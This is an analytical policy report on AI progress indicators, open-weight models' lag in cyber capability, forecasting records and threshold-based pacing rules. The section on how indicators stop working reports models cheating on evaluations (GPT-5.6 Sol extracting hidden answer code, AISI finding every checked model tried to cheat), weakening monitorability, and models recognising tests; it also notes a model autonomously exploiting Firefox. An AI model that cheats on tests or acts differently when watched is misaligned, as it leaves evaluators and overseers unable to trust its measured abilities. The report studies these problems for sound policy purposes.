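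The estimated lag of open-weight models behind closed ones also varies with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026 for general capability, and about seven on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model of October 2026, scored about the same as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Its score of 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index was between those of GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

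Epoch measures its lag of six to seven months up to the date of its analysis. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. If Z.ai kept to that schedule, the lag between releases was only about four to six months. The rest of Epoch's figure is time that passed without a better open-weight model. Both measures are useful, but an analyst who mixed them could report a widening gap when only the method had changed.

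*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. This lag of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew slightly over a similar period, so the trend in one field can't be assumed to hold in another. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American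 models. This is compatible with a short lag, because closed models improved so much in the intervening months.

All these estimates measure the lag from the date a company announces or releases a closed model. The company may have had the capability for months by then, in which case the true lag is longer.

A model's score on an index may also fail to show what it can do on a particular dangerous task. In October 2026 Epoch tested GLM-5.3 in an isolated environment. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that it produced working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. It did not succeed against Chrome. Anthropic had described a similar ability in Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April. If Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, the lag for this ability was a little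 under five months from that announcement. Epoch published its result two months after the weights were released, so officials who relied on outside tests learned late that anyone could download a model with this ability.

### The price of a fixed capability

An ability that costs $10,000 per use is available to fewer people than one that costs $10, even if both models are public. Analysts can track this by choosing a task and a standard of success, and finding the cheapest model that meets the standard. The relevant price is

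cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate.

A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time costs $10 per success. One that costs $6 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs $6.67 per success, so the model with the higher price per attempt is cheaper for each success. This calculation assumes that the user can recognise a success at no cost.

AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12, a 2.5-fold drop. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28, a 45-fold drop.

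The gap between 2.5 and 45 is too wide to give a reliable rate of decline. These are advertised prices, which depend on each seller's profit margin and computing costs. Tasks that both models always solve are also likely to be the easier ones. Prices per token can mislead too. DeepSeek V4-Pro was 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per token but 45 times cheaper per solved task, presumably because it used more tokens. A warning system should therefore keep a fixed set of tasks, including some hard ones, and record the lowest cost per success every few months.

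People may eventually be able to run capable AI models themselves, without buying access from a seller. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

### How long a measure aimed at a few companies can last

Suppose that a government requires the leading companies to restrict access to a dangerous capability. For that capability, the requirement works until an equally capable open-weight model appears:

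useful life of the measure = open-weight lag − response lag.

If open-weight models match a new capability 6.5 months after it first appears, and the government needs three months to restrict the companies that developed it, the restriction works for 3.5 months. If the government needs nine months, people can download the capability 2.5 months before the restriction takes effect. Once the capability is downloadable, restricting the original companies inconveniences their customers without keeping it from anyone else. Later rules can't undo the release either, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and run copies that nobody monitors.

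The restriction still covers newer capabilities. In October 2026, Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, five points above GLM-5.3, so no open-weight model had matched it overall after six months, although one could already attack Firefox. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Rules for a few leading companies can keep covering the newest capabilities, but they restrict any particular capability only temporarily.

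AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses. The repairs have to be finished before the lag ends, but the maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow its reports of security flaws were already struggling to keep up in May. Open-weight developers can also provide some time, as Z.ai did when it gave selected security partners access during a two-week delay, though two weeks is short for repairing widely used software.

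Governments could extend their rules to open-weight developers, but doing so would sacrifice some of the benefits of open models. Organisations can run these models privately and cheaply, and researchers can study them in ways that closed models do not allow. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. The article adds that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but reportedly not open ones so far. When a dangerous capability appears in a closed model, officials therefore have a few months to prepare before open models match it, and no dependable way to extend that period.

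## Combining the indicators and checking them against the record

In November 2026 an official could read that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, that agents still failed at open-ended research, and that a quarter of American firms used AI. These findings have no common unit, so averaging them would be meaningless. An analyst can instead estimate how probable each finding would be if progress were slowing, continuing as before or accelerating, and then combine those probabilities.

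### Weighing one reading

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a reading favours one trajectory over another:

likelihood ratio = probability of the reading under one trajectory / its probability under the other.

Suppose an analyst considers slowed, continued and accelerated progress equally likely, and a capability index then runs well above its old trend for a year. The analyst had estimated beforehand that such a reading had a 5% chance if progress was slowing, 30% if it was continuing and 70% if it was accelerating. All these inputs are illustrative. Bayes' rule multiplies each trajectory's earlier probability by the chance of the reading on that trajectory, then divides each product by the sum of all three, which is 35% here.

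| Trajectory | Probability before | Chance of this reading | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed | 33.3% | 5% | 1.7% | 5% |
| Continued | 33.3% | 30% | 10.0% | 29% |
| Accelerated | 33.3% | 70% | 23.3% | 67% |

The likelihood ratio of accelerated to slowed progress is 14, so the reading comes close to ruling out a slowdown. The ratio of accelerated to continued progress is only 2.3, which is modest evidence for acceleration. The 67% also depends on the starting probabilities. An official who began with 30% for slowed, 60% for continued and 10% for accelerated progress would end with about 6%, 68% and 26%. The two people would still disagree, but both should have changed their odds by the same factor.

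An uneventful year is also evidence. If the index had stayed near its trend, the chances of that result would have been 95%, 70% and 30%, and the equal starting probabilities would have become 49%, 36% and 15%. Analysts who update only after dramatic events will drift towards expecting acceleration regardless of the data.

The inputs are the weak point, because AI has changed pace too rarely for anyone to estimate them from past cases. If the chance under continued progress were 50% instead of 30%, the final probability of acceleration would be 56%. It makes sense to try a range of inputs and see whether the decision changes.

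The same evidence can be strong on one question and weaker on another. Davidson treated METR's assessment of Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence for an explosion. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so readers of the assessment's public version cannot judge for themselves how strongly that evidence favours any of them.

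### When a second indicator adds little

Suppose the time horizon also runs above its trend, with the same chances of 5%, 30% and 70%. If the two readings are independent, applying Bayes' rule again raises the probability of acceleration from 67% to 84%. Independence here means that the first reading would not help someone who already knew the trajectory predict the second.

That is implausible for a capability index and a time horizon that test the same models, mostly on programming and mathematics. The analyst instead needs the chance of the second reading given that the first has occurred. Suppose this is 60% under slowed progress, 80% under continued progress and 90% under accelerated progress. The probability of acceleration then rises only to 70%, so the second indicator adds three points instead of 17.

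Shared tasks cause the same problem within a single indicator. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, the new doubling time was within the old estimate's margin of error. METR pointed out that this margin describes what an entirely new set of tasks might have given, but the two collections overlapped substantially, so some agreement was guaranteed. Even so, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

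Shared sources are harder to notice. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected forecasts that people revised after METR's report on Anthropic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030, and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also moved its dates earlier. An official who counted each revision as new evidence would count METR's report several times.

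The AI Futures Project's own revision has a similar weakness, because several of its methods would be wrong together if Anthropic's recent speedup was a one-off. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used several methods to date a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Most of the dates fell between early 2027 and mid-2028. One method extrapolates Anthropic's ratings of its own automation, another uses self-reported productivity gains, and a third keeps only those runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate for Anthropic.

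To find indicators that fail in different ways, an analyst can check each pair for a single mistake that would push both up. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) looked for alternatives to the time horizon, partly because nobody knows what horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They added AI companies' revenue and the speedup that programmers get from AI. Revenue and a privately held test make a better pair than two programming benchmarks, because a company cannot raise its revenue by training on a benchmark, and the prices, marketing and chip shortages that can distort revenue do not affect the test.

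### How indicators stop working

An indicator is useful only while its readings are more likely under some trajectories than others. As it becomes less informative, the likelihood ratio moves towards 1, which can happen even while the indicator's value keeps rising.

The simplest case is *saturation*, in which models reach the top of a benchmark. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. The next model will score in the nineties whether progress is slow or fast, so its score will be little evidence of how fast AI is improving. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. A sign of saturation is that new models score about the same on the old test but still differ on harder ones.

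*Contamination* occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data. It shows up when a model does much better on old, public questions than on new ones of equal difficulty. To prevent it, evaluators can replace questions every month, generate them at test time, or strictly limit access to them. These precautions would not catch companies that train for the kind of task a benchmark contains without seeing its questions, but a widening gap in performance between practised and unpractised tasks might reveal this.

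Models now also take shortcuts in tests. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same standard scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated the runs with cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
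|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models. That was a reasonable way to judge the model, but because the conclusion relied partly on the trend, it cannot count as evidence that the trend has held.

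UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a similar problem in cybersecurity tests. Every model the institute checked tried to cheat at least sometimes. When asked afterwards, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, so evaluators can't correct scores with a standard deduction.

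Evaluators therefore depend on monitoring, which is getting harder. In May 2026 AISI published a report, based partly on 25 expert interviews, on how oversight of AI might erode. AISI has since tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent's misbehaviour. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

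This could corrupt capability figures too. Suppose a model honestly solves 50% of a set of tasks and cheats on another 20%. If the monitor catches 90% of the cheating, the model scores 52%. A later model with the same ability and rate of cheating would appear to improve to 60% if the monitor caught only half of its cheating. Evaluators can check for this by planting known cases of cheating and publishing the share the monitor catches beside each score.

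Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined the company's published results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, a reviewing system judged that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audit measured behaviour, not ability, so it doesn't establish that capability scores are wrong. But if models increasingly recognise a test, its results are less comparable from year to year.

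A forecast can change what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues observe that influential models of AI progress increasingly shape investment, and more investment could speed up progress. A forecast can also prompt people to delay or prevent the outcome it predicts. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they urge companies and governments to slow it. If governments slowed development and no such AI appeared by the end of 2027, that would not refute the forecast. Forecasters should state such conditions in advance, because otherwise nobody will be able to score the result fairly.

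### The record of past forecasts

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI's scores on four benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected about 13% by mid-2022 and roughly 50% by 2025. AI reached 50% in mid-2022. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, both for 2022 and in a follow-up contest for 2023, but overestimated progress on image recognition that withstands deliberate tampering.

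A larger tournament in 2022 had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions about AI and other global risks. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on questions such as elections and wars, did about as well overall as specialists in each subject. But both groups underestimated AI progress, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters underestimated it the most. General forecasting skill evidently did not carry over to AI progress.

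METR's trend of March 2025 also underestimated progress. A horizon of 50 minutes that doubled every seven months would have reached six hours by November 2026, when METR measured 27 hours. It would not have reached 27 hours until early 2028. Kwa and colleagues had noted that growth might have been faster since 2024, and a doubling time of four months would have given almost exactly 27 hours. Extrapolation therefore worked well only if the forecaster chose the right starting year for the trend.

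The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* described full automation of coding, followed by superintelligence, by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. The group's formal forecasts, however, were turning out too slow. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. In April they moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists four reasons for the change, three of them from METR's time-horizon data.

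In August, Lifland and colleagues barely changed their forecast dates and felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, they made the dates much earlier. They had derived from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, and even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup at least that large by November. If a rival model had given that outcome a 20% chance, the likelihood ratio would have been at least 5 in the rival's favour. The group looked for the flaw in its model but reached no firm conclusion. If METR's estimate is too high, the latest revision could be an overreaction.

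In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a wide range of forecasts over 18 months, including those of a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys. The table gives some of the results.

| Forecasters | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the panel | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
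| Most of the panel | AI assists 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems around 2054 | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

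AI company leaders were the main exception. They were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Over this period, dismissing their forecasts would have been a bigger mistake than believing them, although their commercial interest in fast progress was a good reason for suspicion.

Todd gives two main reasons for making forecasts that were mostly too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a rate halfway between the old and new ones. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* similarly predicted a slowdown a year later, because a growing share of computing was going to reinforcement learning. Todd had also misread low benchmark scores. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so models that do very badly on a benchmark may need only a few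 more such improvements before their scores rise quickly.

Even people who work closely with the data can underestimate AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes how a METR employee made forecasts for the year on 14 January and found the software ones much too conservative about a month later.

Most of the dozens of forecasts from 2025 and 2026 depended on whether the post-2024 trend would continue. It did, so nearly everyone who had predicted a slowdown was wrong at once. Because the results are again correlated, they reveal little about how forecasters would do in a plateau. A sensible correction is to give fast outcomes more probability than instinct suggests while still treating a slowdown as a real possibility.

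Surveys of researchers need particular caution. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between surveys only a year apart. But rewording the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, so a change of that size is a poor warning sign unless the wording stayed the same.

A government can build a better record by having its own analysts write down probabilities and scoring them later. One common score is the squared error:

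score = (stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. If OpenAI's solution counts, that scores (0.07 − 1)² = 0.86. Someone who had said 50% would have scored 0.25, and lower is better. A single question says little about a forecaster, but after fifty or so an agency would know whether its analysts are usually too slow, and by how much.

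The forecasting record should score each subject separately. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviewed a scenario that Kokotajlo published in 2021 and found that its technical predictions mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly did not. Todd's results point to a similar divide between capability and its effects, because most forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. An analyst's excellent record on time horizons is not a reason to place the same trust in their forecasts about jobs or how other governments will react.

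## Setting thresholds that leave governments time to act

To leave themselves enough time to act, officials can start with the decision they may have to make, estimate how long it would take to carry out, and work back to the indicator value at which they would have to begin.

### Which evidence each decision needs

Sarma and colleagues tie security measures to demonstrated capability and economic adjustment to observed effects, such as job losses. They would have governments invest in expertise without waiting for either. Officials planning security measures should assume the shorter plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared does far more harm than building testing capacity too early. They should also look beyond capability, since a model that finds security flaws matters more if attackers can exploit those flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

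Expertise needs steady funding rather than a threshold, because research programmes and skilled evaluators take years to develop, and stopping and restarting them with every new forecast wastes money. Economic policy needs a threshold only for the last step, when a measure takes effect. For example, a government that wants to raise unemployment benefits when job losses reach a certain level has to pass the law and build the payment system beforehand. Sarma and colleagues add that if AI quickly automated a wide range of office work, retraining might fail anyway, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time.

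### Working back from the event

One of the events that Sarma and colleagues would treat as a reason to revise plans is AI completing software projects of several weeks alone. Take four weeks, or 160 working hours, as the event. If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate,

lead time = doubling time × log₂(event value / present value).

The horizon has to double log₂(160/27) = 2.57 times to go from 27 to 160 hours. That takes about 9 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, and about 18 months at the older estimate of seven months. Counting from METR's November report, the dates are August 2027 and May 2028. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, still cites seven months, and an official who relied on it would expect to have about twice as much time. These dates are for the horizon at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is still about five times shorter,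 it reaches 160 hours in roughly 18 months at the faster rate or 34 months at the slower one.

Governments have often needed longer than that. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply 51 months later, in August 2025. President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI and other sensitive technologies in August 2023, and the Treasury's regulation took effect 17 months later, in January 2025. Biden's October 2023 order on AI was much faster. It used a 1950 law on defence production and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. It was also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

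These periods determine where the threshold has to be:

threshold value = event value / 2^(response lag / doubling time).

| Measure | Time it took | Threshold if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Threshold if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (EU AI Act) | 51 months | 31 seconds | 1 hour |
| Regulation (US investment rule) | 17 months | 6 hours | 30 hours |
| Emergency order (US reporting order) | 3 months | 90 hours | 119 hours |

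At the faster rate, governments would have needed to start a law of this kind years ago and the regulation in about January 2026, when the best model on METR's chart had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. They still have time to start only the order, and less time than the table shows. Evaluators might need a month to test a model and publish the result. The human timings used to calculate the horizon could also be wrong by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about four months of progress. Adding both raises the order's lead time from three months to eight and lowers its threshold from 90 hours to 34. At the current pace, public models would reach 34 hours just over five weeks after METR's November report.

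A legislature can shorten the response lag by passing a law in advance that gives an agency a specific power but lets the agency use it only once an indicator crosses a threshold. The lag after a warning is then the time needed to issue an order. The date the law takes effect still matters. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect nine months after signature, according to the dates in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), and nine months is the whole lead time at the faster rate.

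### When preparing is worth the cost

Preparing costs money whether or not the event happens. If preparation costs *C* and would avert a loss of *L* should the event occur, it pays on average when

probability of the event > *C* / *L*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage (Amodei, 2026). IFP wants Congress to give CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year. Suppose such an attack would do $200 billion of damage and a better-funded CAISI would avert 1% of it, or $2 billion. Spending $84 million is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack that year is above 4.2% (84/2,000). Suppose instead that restricting AI research would cost $20 billion and avert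 half of the damage. The restriction is then worthwhile only if the chance is above 20% (20/100).

The rule's inputs are mostly guesses, especially the share of the loss that preparation would avert. That share is zero if the preparation finishes after the event, so the lead-time calculation has to come first. The rule also ignores the option of acting later. If there is time to spare, it may make more sense to wait three months for better evidence than to act on a weak signal. For the largest losses, such as human extinction, the required probability becomes so small that every measure satisfies the rule, including ones that wouldn't work.

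An even lower probability justifies preparation that would be useful anyway, such as hiring evaluators. CSET's workshop report concluded that the mere possibility of an extreme acceleration warranted preparation now.

### Automatic triggers and mandatory reviews

An automatic trigger puts a measure into force as soon as an indicator crosses its threshold. A mandatory review requires a named body to decide by a set date, but that body may decide to do nothing. The trigger saves the months officials might spend arguing about what a result means. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, gives another reason to commit early. A government that plans to wait for a milestone may change its mind, or may agree that AI has reached it only after more dangerous ones have passed.

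Recent measurements show that an automatic trigger could misfire badly. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. If a trigger had been set at 34 hours, that scoring rule would have determined whether an entire industry was restricted. A reviewer could have looked at other evidence, as METR did.

The 50% figure for automated research has a similar problem, because it depends on what counts as "substantially automated". Sarma and colleagues, who are wary of trip wires, propose it as a reason to reassess plans, but even a reassessment needs that definition. In Anthropic's August ratings, Claude "leads" 26% of the research (level 4 on Epoch AI's scale), but according to Bodkin and colleagues, the share at level 3 ("collaborates") or higher is above 90%. Anthropic is therefore far past the threshold if "substantially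 automated" means level 3, but only about halfway there if it means level 4. The level-4 share was under 1% in February, so it has risen by an average of about four points a month. Even if that rate stays constant, the share will pass 50% in about February 2027. A threshold for research automation therefore has to specify both the level and who assigns the ratings.

Some researchers doubt that any such line can work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Many were nevertheless sceptical about defining red lines for it. "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger, one of them said. For example, evaluators can check whether a model completes a 160-hour project, but people fear a runaway acceleration, which evaluators might be able to confirm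 only when it was well under way. This is a strong argument against attaching drastic measures to a single number, but a weaker one against reviews, because their purpose is to check whether the number is still related to the danger.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a different kind of threshold, based on whether people still understand the research. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors pick a piece of work and question the staff responsible for it, who must answer without AI. If the staff can't explain the work, it stops until they can, and repeated failures can halt a whole unit's releases. The chance that *n* audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, where *f* is the share of work that would fail. If that share is 10%, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding a failure. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of this size would take about 1,000 hours of auditors'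 time and 150 hours of company staff time, excluding setup.

Nobody has yet tried these audits at a leading company. They also measure oversight rather than speed, so a company could pass while its models improved dangerously fast. Their advantage is that they don't require anyone to forecast AI progress.

The choice between automatic triggers and reviews can depend on how harmful a mistake would be. Extra reporting and testing are cheap and easy to reverse, so they can start automatically. Restrictions merit a review with a deadline, and a mild default measure that applies if the responsible body misses it. Without a default, the body's easiest response to a difficult result is to delay the review.

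### Proposals to slow or redirect automated research

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI research. Their letter did not specify what pacing would involve, and several groups have since proposed details.

IFP proposes that analysts specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company passed that level, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to spreading existing AI through the economy or making further automation safer. AI progress could still be much faster than it is today. IFP recommends 23 preparatory measures but sets no threshold values, and it asks how long policymakers would have to decide. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will fully automate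 AI research by 2028, while a simple METR model projects that 99% of AI research tasks will be automated in 2032. A law that took as long as the EU's AI Act would arrive in early 2031 if work on it started now, which is before the METR date but after the company leaders' date.

Amodei's September plan has three steps: outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Bodkin and colleagues describe the limits on pace as *capability checkpoints*, conditions that depend on how capable a company's models have become. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, which would require a company to wait after training a new frontier model before using it to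 develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which could get longer, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The AI Futures Project offers four options, roughly in order of difficulty:

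- **A temporary pause** on improving the most capable models, including those a company uses only internally.
- **Compute floors.** Each company spends at least 70% of its computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research. Only 5% is left for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety work, so they would gain little by disguising other research as safety.
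- **A lag.** Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research.
- **A risk ceiling.** Outside assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government sets a monthly maximum, perhaps 1%.

The group prefers the ceiling in principle, because it would let a company continue when it had good evidence of safety. But the group admits that 1% a month is enormously high by aviation standards, and that companies would press the assessors for lower estimates. Computing shares are cruder but easier to check.

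The three proposed waits differ greatly in strength. If trained models follow the time-horizon trend, with horizons doubling every *T* months, a wait of *w* months makes the newest model's horizon 2^(*w*/*T*) times that of the best model allowed to do research.

| Wait | Proposed by | Ratio if *T* is 3.6 months | Ratio if *T* is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic, for itself | 1.1 | 1.05 |
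| 60 to 90 days | Amodei, for a law | 1.5 to 1.8 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| 9 months | AI Futures Project | 5.7 | 2.4 |

A fixed wait restricts companies more when progress is faster. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, since people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development can accept the rule because they expect it to be a small burden.

### Objections to pacing

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and wants companies to stop altogether. He assumes that dangerous capability will arrive six model generations after self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals are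 upper limits on the delay, because companies would keep using their older models during each wait. The objection is convincing against the voluntary version but less so against the proposed law.

Others think no slowdown will happen. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that a pause is "literally impossible" and doubted that Amodei sincerely wants one. Competition makes voluntary restraint fragile, so both Amodei and the AI Futures Project rely on evaluators inside the companies to check compliance. Those evaluators could show whether a company had slowed down, but they couldn't make an unwilling company agree to a slowdown.

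The US government may also lack the legal authority to act in time. The AI Futures Project believes the government could require pacing today with little preparation. A reader commented on its post that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps, and that passing a new one would take too long. The group acknowledges that some of its options may need Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American AI legislation has largely stalled. The Democrats take control of both chambers in January and could pass a bill, though the White House might resist it.

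The most common objection to a purely American slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. Slower American progress would also leave less to steal while companies improved their security. These are one group's estimates. If they are right, the slowdown could gain about a year at most, so it should expire well before a year has passed unless other countries join.

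Finally, slowing AI could delay medical and economic benefits. IFP replies that moving computing power from internal research to customers would spread those benefits sooner. That applies to benefits existing models can provide, but a cure that only a better model could find could still be delayed.

### A threshold written out in full

The example below is for the United States and assumes Congress has already given the Commerce Department the necessary power. The goal is to have a tested order in force before public models can complete four-week software projects half the time.

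| Part | Provision |
|---|---|
| Indicator | 50% time horizon of the best public model on METR's November 2026 tasks; detected cheating counts as failure |
| Value | 34 hours, as METR's central estimate for any one model. If METR can give only a lower limit, CAISI uses that limit. If nobody has produced an estimate within 30 days of a major release, CAISI treats the threshold as crossed |
| Data source | METR's published results, with CAISI repeating the tests on the model concerned |
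| Responsible body | CAISI conducts the review; the Secretary of Commerce decides |
| Automatic action | From day 1, leading companies report monthly on the share of their research that AI leads (level 4 or above) and the computing power it uses |
| Review | By day 30, CAISI reports whether the result holds on other tasks and whether the model has dangerous capabilities. By day 60, the Secretary issues the prepared order or publishes reasons for not doing so |
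| Order | From day 90, companies wait 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and outside auditors check compliance. If the Secretary has not decided by day 60, a 30-day wait applies instead |
| Expiry | The order ends after six months unless the Secretary renews it with published reasons. The threshold itself ends on 31 December 2027 |

The value is 160 / 2^(8/3.6), or about 34 hours, where 3.6 months is the doubling time and the eight months are three for the order, one for measurement and four for error in the human timings. CAISI should recalculate it whenever METR changes its tasks or its estimate of the doubling time. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the value would be 72 hours.

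## What company policies and current laws already require

The United States has no threshold of this kind in force. The closest equivalents are voluntary policies in which AI companies define dangerous levels of capability and describe what they will do if their models reach them. The laws in force mostly apply based on how much computing power a company used to train a model. They require the company to publish plans and report incidents, but they don't require it to slow down.

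### How three companies define automated AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives two ways to cross the threshold. One is for the company's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in overall capabilities. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current on 2 December.

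OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical, and AI self-improvement is one of the categories it tracks. Google DeepMind calls its equivalents critical capability levels. The table uses version 2 of OpenAI's framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

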